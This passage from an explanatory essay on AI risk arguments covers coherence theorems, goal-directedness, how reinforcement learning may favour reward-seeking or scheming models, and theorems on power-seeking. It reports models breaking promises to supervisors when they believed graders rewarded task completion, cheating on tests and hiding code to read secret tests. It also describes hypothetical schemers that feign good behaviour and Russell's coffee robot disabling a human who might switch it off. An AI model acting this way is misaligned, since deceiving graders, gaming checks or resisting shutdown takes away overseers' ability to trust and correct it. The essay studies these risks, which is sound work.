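Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that the main gap is instead that nobody has explained what it would mean for a real machine to be an expected utility maximiser. Grace's reply to Shah requires preferences that exist inside the system, separately from what it does. But Grace suggests recognising such a preference by its tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour.

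Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a video game, who dies when the number reaches zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage. A score like this might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But it wouldn't help someone design an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues. Ngo thinks utility is similarly unhelpful for understanding how an AI works inside, and that theorems about utility make the idea look better understood than it is.

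Researchers have since tried to give a better account. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) takes a proposed goal, such as a mouse getting some cheese, and measures how well we can predict the mouse's behaviour by assuming it pursues the cheese with some level of skill. An incompetent mouse can still count as goal-directed. Oddly, a mouse that always avoids the cheese can too, because its behaviour is just as predictable, although the paper suggests giving it a negative score.

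*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a high score on this measure shows that behaviour fits some goal, not that the goal is the system's own. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with the measure and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be true, but if "it is after the cheese" correctly predicts what a machine does in new situations, anyone in its way should take that prediction seriously, whether or not the goal is really there. Ngo's complaint still applies to systems that nobody has built yet, because we can't measure their behaviour and don't know enough about how minds work to deduce it.

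### Must an agent be able to rank everything?

Some philosophers dispute the claim that avoiding losses requires an agent to maximise anything. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that AI safety writers usually cite and found that none shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses at all. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

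Completeness is the weak point. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg probably wouldn't settle the choice, though it would if you were exactly indifferent, as you would be between two pots of $10. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap. An agent with even one can't be an expected utility maximiser, because no pair of numbers can represent how it compares the two options.

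There is a money pump for this case too. You start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. You had no preference against either swap, but you have lost a dollar. Nothing forced you to make both swaps, though. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing something you like less than an option you have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, you would then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and, under fairly mild assumptions, never requires it to act against its preferences.

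Shah responded by proving a small coherence theorem, which shows that an agent that can't be money-pumped has no circular preferences of a certain kind. Thornley answered that avoiding circular preferences isn't enough to make an agent a maximiser. They agreed on most of the mathematics but disagreed about how misleading it was to leave out the assumption of completeness. Thornley seems to have the stronger case, because completeness is a large part of what the arguments are meant to establish, as Thornley argues in a later discussion, *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*

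Other critics have tried to show that incomplete preferences lead to losses after all. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent that avoids such losses must be maximising utility. Thornley replied that the argument covers only one short-sighted decision rule. An older philosophy paper, *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, is harder to dismiss. It argues that an agent with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it follows the very natural principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never turns out worse. According to the paper, the resulting money pump is more serious than the one for completeness.

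By contrast, Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out a rule for making a series of choices that lets such an agent avoid any loss it can foresee. One objection is that the agent would just pick a plan at the start and then behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that, at least when the agent knows what it might face, repeated choices don't shrink the set of options it is willing to take. So if we watched the agent once, we might think it preferred the album, but if we ran it again with a dollar added to one side, it might choose either.

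Real systems may or may not have such gaps in their preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare answers for AI companies generally have to pick one and can't say that two answers are incomparable. A reward model that gives every answer a single score can't have gaps, though the network trained against it might still have them. Researchers have begun to measure how complete and consistent language models' preferences are, as in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

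### Is it worth being impossible to exploit?

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that an advanced AI would bother to avoid every money pump, even if violating any of the axioms exposed it to one. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then their three-member board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each member is consistent. Boards survive because hardly anyone is in a position to exploit their circular preferences.

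A machine would gain little from satisfying the axioms if nobody was likely to offer it trades that exploit violations of them. Someone who wanted to cheat it could still lie to it, which works just as well on an expected utility maximiser. Perfect consistency would also take far too much computation, because the machine would have to work out the best action for every detailed state of the world. Developers might do better to teach the system about finance instead.

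The continuity axiom doesn't have a full money pump. An agent violates continuity if it refuses to accept any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome. It may then pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, and Gustafsson agrees that the argument for continuity is only *almost* a money pump.

Bales's view is fairly close to Grace's. Competition and training will probably push advanced systems towards behaving like maximisers, especially in situations where they often lose out by not doing so. It is much harder to say how close they will get. Any system people build will be only approximately coherent, and one contributor to the discussion of what coherence arguments prove knew of no theorem about such systems.

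### Pseudo-agents

Grace calls a machine a pseudo-agent if it pushes towards an outcome but doesn't take every effective chance to bring it about. Perfect maximisation is computationally infeasible, so every real machine with a goal is a pseudo-agent, and so is every person. Pseudo-agents differ enormously in degree, and Grace's scale runs from a thermostat to a heating system with its own mining empire. A thermostat that also opens and closes the windows intelligently is only a little above the bottom, and people may not be very far up either.

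A weak pseudo-agent can still be very useful. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable by forecasting demand and drawing up business strategies, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because they didn't learn to do that sort of thing.

Pressure to be coherent might make a system behave more like a maximiser, but not necessarily. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so its attempt to become consistent has left it as incoherent as before. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful corrections, but nobody knows.

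Buyers may not want machines to become much stronger maximisers either. Employers often prefer someone who reliably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unexpected ways. If a stronger maximiser is more likely to do something its owner hates, the owner has a reason to buy a weaker one. But this gives other people only limited protection, because a company that sells heating systems will worry more about customers whose houses get too hot than about people who live next to the mine that supplies it.

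## Does training make AI systems more goal-directed?

A neural network starts out as random numbers, so any lasting goals it has come from how people train it. We can ask what kinds of behaviour the usual training methods favour, rather than what a perfectly rational machine would do, and then test the systems those methods produce.

Richard Ngo, who compared utility to health points, thinks agency is a bundle of abilities that a system acquires only if training selects for them. Ngo lists six:

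- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally united behind the plan it judges best.
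- Flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change.

Each of these properties comes in degrees, and a system can have some without the others. Stockfish plans, judges plans by their outcomes and adapts to its opponent's moves, but it has no self-awareness, and nothing beyond the current game affects its choices. A model trained only to predict text might know a lot about the world but represent nothing about itself. Ngo compares such a system to the human visual system, which is very useful but not very goal-directed.

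Ngo suggests that understanding the world and wanting to change it go together in humans because evolution favoured ancestors who acted on what they understood, and that a machine trained to answer questions, which has no such history, may understand the world without wanting to change it. It may even be easier to build a machine that does science than one with anything like desires, since tasks that are hard for people are often easy for AI, and vice versa.

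However, Ngo also describes training that would select for agency. A system that has to act for a long time in an open-ended environment will do better if it accounts for distant effects, and competition with other agents increases the pressure to do so. Ngo expects companies to favour such training because it will produce the most useful systems.

### Wanting as a by-product

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that building AI that can do impressive enough things will tend to make it want things. *Learning to Want*, part of the book's online supplement, uses "want" to mean that a system reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and stays focused as circumstances change. The word doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

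*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), gives the fullest short version of the argument. Long projects in a complicated world never go to plan, so to finish one, a machine needs both the skill to foresee and get round obstacles and a disposition to keep going. MIRI concludes that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. People noticed that ChatGPT didn't seem to want anything and that it was bad at large engineering projects, and MIRI thinks the two are connected. OpenAI's o1, which did more planning than earlier language models, was also more tenacious.

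According to this argument, persistence is dangerous because a person standing in the way of an AI trying to get a ball up a hill is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

Training on long tasks will favour agents that don't give up, because an agent that gives up at the first error message will fail almost any task that takes a day. The claim that such agents will also resist people who try to stop them needs more support. MIRI's main example is Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent, but its persistence is limited to the game, and it never tries to stop anyone from closing the program partway through. A coding agent that has practised getting round missing files and failed installations will be good at that. Whether it treats an engineer's request to stop as another obstacle depends on whether its training taught it to distinguish the two.

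Ngo and MIRI disagree less than they seem to. Ngo says that agency requires selection, and MIRI says that long, hard tasks provide that selection. But Ngo can imagine a model that answers questions no human can answer and has none of the six abilities, whereas MIRI thinks goal-directedness is very nearly necessary for superintelligence. AI companies now train models on long tasks, so for their products this difference matters less than what exactly the training selects for.

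### Rewarding results instead of resemblance

A model trained by imitation learns to give a higher probability to whatever a person wrote or did next. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task and something scores the results. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network after each attempt τ in proportion to

(R(τ) − b) × ∇ ln p(τ)

R(τ) is the attempt's score, b is the average score on that task, and p(τ) is the probability the model gave to the whole attempt. The gradient ∇ ln p(τ) is the direction to adjust the model to make the attempt more likely. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and passes the tests twice, so the average score is 0.25. Training strengthens everything the model did in the two successful attempts with a weight of 0.75, and weakens everything it did in the other six with a weight of 0.25.

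If a human programmer fixed the same bug by changing three lines in one file, imitation training would penalise a model for finding a neater fix in a different file. Reinforcement learning would reward either fix equally, and would give the same reward for deleting the test unless the scoring catches that.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model good and bad behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. It also favours systems that track the outcome. If different tasks require different approaches, a model that can work out what will pass the tests does better than one that follows a fixed routine.

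Training a model to imitate human text can also produce goal-directed behaviour, because the people who wrote the text had goals. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, remarks on how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. But training a model to predict text doesn't reward it for making a character more determined than the text suggests.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning produces planning that nobody designed. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) put simple agents in a simulated world where they had to explore, remember where food was and stay alive. The agents were "model-free", meaning nobody gave them a way to simulate the future, but they developed structured exploration and a form of implicit planning. The researchers needed methods borrowed from neuroscience to detect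 these behaviours, which the total score alone wouldn't have revealed. Ngo had guessed that model-free training would still lead to planning.

None of this shows which outcome a system will pursue. The maze agents collected useless keys even though their reward for opening chests was perfectly accurate. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this problem with more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how the agents' behaviour generalised. If that holds for larger systems, what stands out during training could matter as much as what the developers meant to reward.

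### Different motives with the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats training as a process that selects among patterns inside a network. A pattern is any computation that influences what the system does, from "close every bracket" to "get a high score". A pattern gains influence when it leads to actions that training rewards.

Take a coding agent that earns a reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. Very different motives could bring it the highest possible reward:

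- A reward-seeker does whatever it expects to score well.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as a world with more paperclips, and scores well so that developers will deploy it with its goals intact.
- A kludge has many narrow motives and habits that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

Developers could try to tell them apart by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then retrain it. The schemer would probably refuse, to avoid giving itself away. The kludge's response would depend on which of its habits the offer triggered. The schemer most resembles the chess robot, while a kludge may hardly be goal-directed at all and may keep behaving much as it did in training.

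Schemers, reward-seekers and kludges can all earn the same reward, so something else must determine which one training produces. Schemers might be more likely because a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. But a schemer has to work out each time that scoring well serves its goal, a step that a reward-seeker can skip. Kludges are fast and reliable on familiar tasks but do badly in new environments, where training then strengthens more general motives. Training also starts from a text predictor full of human habits and stops long before it has found the best possible behaviour. Many current models probably never discover some of the cheats that would have earned reward.

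Developers want a system to be motivated to follow their instructions, but that motive is at a disadvantage wherever disobeying would score better. Readers pointed out that the essay leaves out reflection, a system's own thinking about what it should want, and that it is unclear how the essay's model applies to systems that keep learning after deployment.

Developers usually try to prevent mistakes like the key-collecting one by making training more varied, but this may favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across environments. In each environment, 1% of attempts succeed through a trick that works only there, and 0.1% succeed through a general strategy of predicting what the grader will reward. With five environments, training rewards each local trick about 20 times and the general strategy about 10 times. With 50 environments, it rewards each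 local trick only about twice, but the general strategy about 10 times. This example ignores that strategies become more common as training reinforces them, but it shows why variety helps a strategy that works everywhere.

*Physics of RL* analyses this in a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to become dominant. Each tenfold fall in the starting rate multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

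Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It presents the framework as a shared way to compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate this subject. The paper also predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

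AI models already write code that produces the expected test answers without solving the problem, and they play down faults in their own work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system trying to do well in training and evaluations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that such motives are far from certain to arise. Developers can, for instance, tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that rewarding the shortcut doesn't teach the model to disobey.

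### Siding with the grader

A model that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what models believed about their graders.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses single quotes more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The researchers made the two preferences conflict because a model that learned only the grader's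 preference might assume that users share it. They also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model that saw them there might suspect a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the public did not use these versions. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the opposing preference belonged to users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. There was little change when neither of the two conflicting authorities was the grader. Training therefore seems to have increased the models' sensitivity to graders in particular.

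The next tasks involved honesty instead of quotation marks. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the job without that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

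The belief about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. In the 87% condition, the documents also described OpenAI's leadership as demanding honesty, and the model sometimes mentioned this in its written reasoning before breaking the promise anyway. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying reports.

This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a system more goal-directed. Asking what the grader would reward predicts behaviour in a new situation much better for the late model than for the early one. The evidence also points to a rather limited goal, since aiming for a high score on the current task gives a system a reason to cheat but little reason to gather resources for later use. The method doesn't distinguish between a model that seeks reward for its own sake and one that seeks it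 as a means to something else.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four kinds of task it indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attributed this to weak training and the original model's existing preference for graders. Even if the method is biased towards graders, a constant bias wouldn't produce a rise during training. The rise was smaller and less certain on some tasks, including ordinary programming exercises.

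A first attempt to repeat the experiment on another model found no such effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project posted on the forum LessWrong, vigji (2026) tested Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One project on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The behaviour that training rewards probably matters a lot. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

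### Why people buy agents

Training methods follow demand, and Gwern argues that demand will always favour agents over tools, because a tool leaves more work to its user and a person who approves every step delays the work relatively more as the machine gets faster. Suppose that a machine does nine hours of work on a project and a person spends one hour checking it. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 hours, more than half of which is checking, and no further increase in speed can bring the total below an hour.

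Human checking often stops improving an AI system's decisions, which removes a reason people might have to accept the delay it causes. In "advanced chess", humans and computers play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also do everything a tool can, by taking no action except to answer. So, given enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

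I think the economic argument is the stronger of the two. A system can choose what to study, as AlphaZero chooses which line of play to examine, without having a goal in the outside world. The argument that an agent can always act as a tool compares the best possible systems and leaves out the risk that an agent does something terrible.

The market has mostly developed as Gwern predicted. By late 2026, AI agents were routinely writing software, running commands and working through long projects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, it reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

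METR's time-horizon figures support MIRI's claim that better performance on long tasks comes with more persistence, because a model can't finish a 27-hour task without recovering from a lot of setbacks. The figures don't measure how far into the future consequences affect a system's choices. A model could finish such a task without giving any weight to what happens afterwards.

Grace, however, argues that buyers also pay for predictability, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents. Current products show signs of this. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a risky command, which is a small step back towards being a tool. But many also let users turn these requests off, because answering them is tedious.

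Buyers can only pay for predictability they can see, though. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the highest rate it had detected in any public model on its standard agent setup, and Højmark and colleagues describe how the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the contents of secret tests. A customer who caught an agent doing this might switch to another, but if nobody caught it, the agent would appear to do excellent work.

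### Measuring goals and coherence

Several groups have tried to measure directly how goal-directed or coherent a system is, and their results seem to conflict. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) argues for tests that intervene on a system to determine whether it has mechanisms that store a goal or only behaves as if it had one. Changing a model's beliefs is roughly this kind of test, but most other measures rely on observing what a system does.

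MacDermott and colleagues measure in bits how much a supposed goal improves our predictions. Suppose their mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If we assume nothing about what the mouse wants, both directions are equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the mouse goes to the cheese every time, assuming that it wants cheese removes the whole bit. If it does so 80% of the time, the assumption removes about 0.28 bits, and if it does so half the time, nothing. The highest possible score rises with the number of options. A system that chooses among 32 equally available moves could score five bits, so a chess player's higher score wouldn't by itself show that it is more single-minded than the mouse.

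It also barely distinguishes a system that lacks an ability from one that doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They first used small subtasks to estimate a model's abilities, such as measuring blocks, making a plan and carrying it out. Then they gave it a larger task that needed these abilities together, and compared its result with what its abilities should have allowed. If a model would earn 20 points by acting at random and should earn 80 by fully using its abilities, but actually earns 50, it has used half of its potential. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed in this sense. Urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

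Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how consistent models' stated preferences are. They asked models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and checked how well a single scale of value explained their choices. If a model answered at random, about a quarter of all triples of outcomes would be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% were. Larger models' choices also fitted a single scale better.

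This looks like the growing coherence that Omohundro predicted, but *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, points the other way. They gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that is the same every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

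Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has an incoherence of 0, and a model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has an incoherence of 1, though both have the same average squared error. In all the tasks and leading models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to fail more consistently on easy tasks, but in several settings they were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

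| | What it compares | High score means |
|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Behaviour with what a proposed goal predicts | The goal predicts the behaviour well |
| Everitt and colleagues | Results with what the model's abilities allow | The model makes full use of its abilities |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Stated choices with each other | The choices fit one scale of value |
| Hägele and colleagues | Errors with each other over repeated attempts | The failures are mostly random |

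Much of the conflict goes away once we distinguish having consistent preferences from carrying out a plan coherently. A person can rank 500 outcomes fairly consistently and still be disorganised when planning a wedding. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for quick choices between two descriptions, so the models faced no obstacles and had no plan to lose track of.

Incoherence is also the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount, so a rise in incoherence doesn't mean that a model has become worse at pursuing its goal. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a better model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. Incoherence is 20% for the first model and 75% for the second, even though the second has both lower bias and lower variance.

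The o3 experiments are harder to reconcile with the idea that failures are mostly accidents, because a model that breaks its promise 87% of the time is failing very consistently. But that task offered a simple choice between keeping a promise and finishing a job, and the model had a clear belief about which would be rewarded. A long, messy project has many more ways to go wrong by chance. Hägele and colleagues also tested models from 2025, when METR's time horizons were a few hours at most. They studied failed attempts, whereas METR counts successful ones, so a model could become steadily better at finishing day-long projects while its remaining failures stayed as random as before.

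## Does almost every goal give a reason to seek power?

Premise 2 of the argument for danger is that power would help a machine achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. If so, a machine that steers reliably towards an outcome is more worrying. In the best-known illustration, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot whose only job is to fetch the coffee can't do so if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

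In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. In their view, humans have this drive because we evolved as social animals, and a machine would lack it unless somebody built it in.

Russell replied with a toy problem in a public exchange on Facebook. A robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee, a human has a small chance of switching it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human's chance of stopping it is 1%, the robot has a 99% chance of fetching the coffee if it leaves the button alone and a 100% chance if it presses it. A robot that maximises its chance of fetching the coffee will press the button, even if it has no hatred or love of power.

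LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective that included no safeguards.

Russell is right about the toy problem, and the point about evolution doesn't change that. But he chose the reward, supplied the button and attached no penalty to pressing it. We can't tell from one example whether most goals would lead a machine to do something similar in most situations.

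### What most rewards favour

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer this with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states with rules for how an agent's actions move it between them. Every state has a reward, and a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the agent's horizon. When γ is near 0, only the next state matters, and when it is near 1, the distant future matters almost as much as the present. The agent follows the best possible policy for its rewards.

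They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

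Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanently switched-off agent gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

Suppose a robot can enter either shutdown, which it can never leave, or a hallway leading to three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. Each state has a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution. If only long-run reward counts, the robot should head for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have it, so shutdown is best one time in four and the hallway is best three times in four. But if only the next reward counts, the robot compares shutdown with the hallway itself, and each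 is best half the time. So the bias against shutdown comes from the robot's long horizon as well as from the number of rooms.

The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and shuffle which state gets which. If the four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six. In general, suppose the futures open to an agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of the futures open to it after another. Then, under certain conditions, the choice with more futures is better than the other in at least as many shuffles as it is worse. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

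In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads immediately to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of other states. For most reward functions, whether or not they relate to the game's normal score, a far-sighted player therefore does best by avoiding the ghost. The same reasoning can favour good behaviour. A robot crossing a room with a vase will tend not to smash the vase straight away, because it can't undo the damage.

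This theorem does not carry over directly to real machines. The version that covers Pac-Man applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Another version covers every horizon but requires symmetries that few environments have. Both concern perfect policies in finite worlds, and even superhuman trained systems are rarely perfect. Going to a state with more power can also be a detour for most goals, because power is an average over goals and a few that benefit greatly from the state can raise it. Turner and colleagues construct a case where this happens.

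They also go beyond their proof when they discuss people, conjecturing that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power means disempowering others.

### Power without knowing the goal

Tarsney proves something more general, because his random agent doesn't have to add up rewards step by step. It can have any preferences over final outcomes, as long as it prefers some to others. Tarsney assumes it maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for expecting AI to do so. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities its choices can give to different outcomes.

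In the simplest case, one situation gives an agent more power than another if the agent can do everything in the first that it could do in the second, and something else besides. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the first. Suppose an agent can keep a choice between tea, coffee and juice, or give up the juice. If juice is its favourite, it keeps all three options. Otherwise it doesn't care, so it tosses a coin. Juice is its favourite one time in three, so it keeps all three options in that third of cases and in half of the rest, which makes two times in three overall.

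Tarsney gets a much stronger result from interiority, the condition that the situation with more power extends the agent's abilities in every direction. Suppose an agent with little money can give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. With more money, it could raise the 50% to 90%, leaving the others 5% each. The money makes whatever the agent wants more likely, so an agent with randomly chosen goals will choose the money with probability 1.

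The agent will also take a risk to get the money. If only one of the three outcomes is worth anything to it, the money raises its chance of success from 50% to 90%, so it should accept up to a 44% risk of ending up with nothing. If it would be equally happy with two of the three, the money raises its chance of a good outcome from 75% to 95%, so it should accept a risk of only up to about 21%. An agent that is easier to please still has a reason to want the money, but a weaker one.

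Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate several items on Bostrom's list of convergent means. Destruction leaves an agent with only one possible future. An agent that survives can usually produce much the same future by doing nothing, so survival keeps that option and adds others. Free information is similar because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

However, nearly every real choice rules out some options. An AI system that steals from its employer gains money but loses the employer's trust, so stealing and staying honest each leave open options that the other rules out. It would help to have a single measure of power that predicts which of any two situations an agent with a random goal would probably choose.

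Tarsney proves that no such measure exists. His proof compares two kinds of power that suit different goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent has two options. It can rule out one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/3, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6.

| | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it raises one |
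|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes nearly every outcome wants the power to prevent the one it dislikes, while an agent that dislikes nearly every outcome wants the power to promote the one it likes. If we don't know an agent's goals, we can't say which type it is more likely to be. Any ranking of the two kinds of power will therefore be wrong for some population of agents. This is a serious limitation, because instrumental convergence was appealing as a way to predict what an agent would do without knowing its goals.

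Near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can make almost any outcome almost certain doesn't have to trade one kind of power for another. Nearly every expected utility maximiser would want such power, unless it had to give up a great deal to get it or its prospects were already very good. But an agent with strong rivals can't get anything close to absolute power, and it may lose things it wants by trying. So the argument applies most to a single system that is far stronger than everybody else, and relatively little to systems that are one party among many.

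### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for danger needs the claim about catastrophe, but most of the evidence supports the claim that power would help. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows that "money would help" doesn't imply "I will take it". Even an agent willing to take some power may stop well short of catastrophe, as people's attitudes to power show. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, few of us rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't find the prospect very appealing.

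Turner and Tarsney prove things about what agents would choose, so their results support more than the claim that power would help. But their agents have scruples only if the goals they were given happen to include them. If we pick values for outcomes at random, a concern for human welfare will hardly ever turn up in the right place. We can't use the theorems to find out whether Thorstad's scruples are typical of real agents, because they start from the assumption that we know nothing about that.

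More power for a machine also needn't mean less for people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that the group would accept any toppings one of them suggested. By his definition, each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. Turner's definition doesn't assume conflict either, and even a machine whose only goal was to save the whales would have a reason to stay switched on.

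Thorstad accepts that training will give systems somewhat wrong goals, but a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would not endanger anybody. Thorstad expects these errors to become less severe as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, since a language model can easily explain why it would be silly to collect keys and ignore the chests they open.

That seems too optimistic. The late version of o3 sometimes broke its promise about the editing tool even after noting that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, so understanding what people want isn't enough to ensure that a model does it. But breaking such a promise is far less serious than disempowering humanity.

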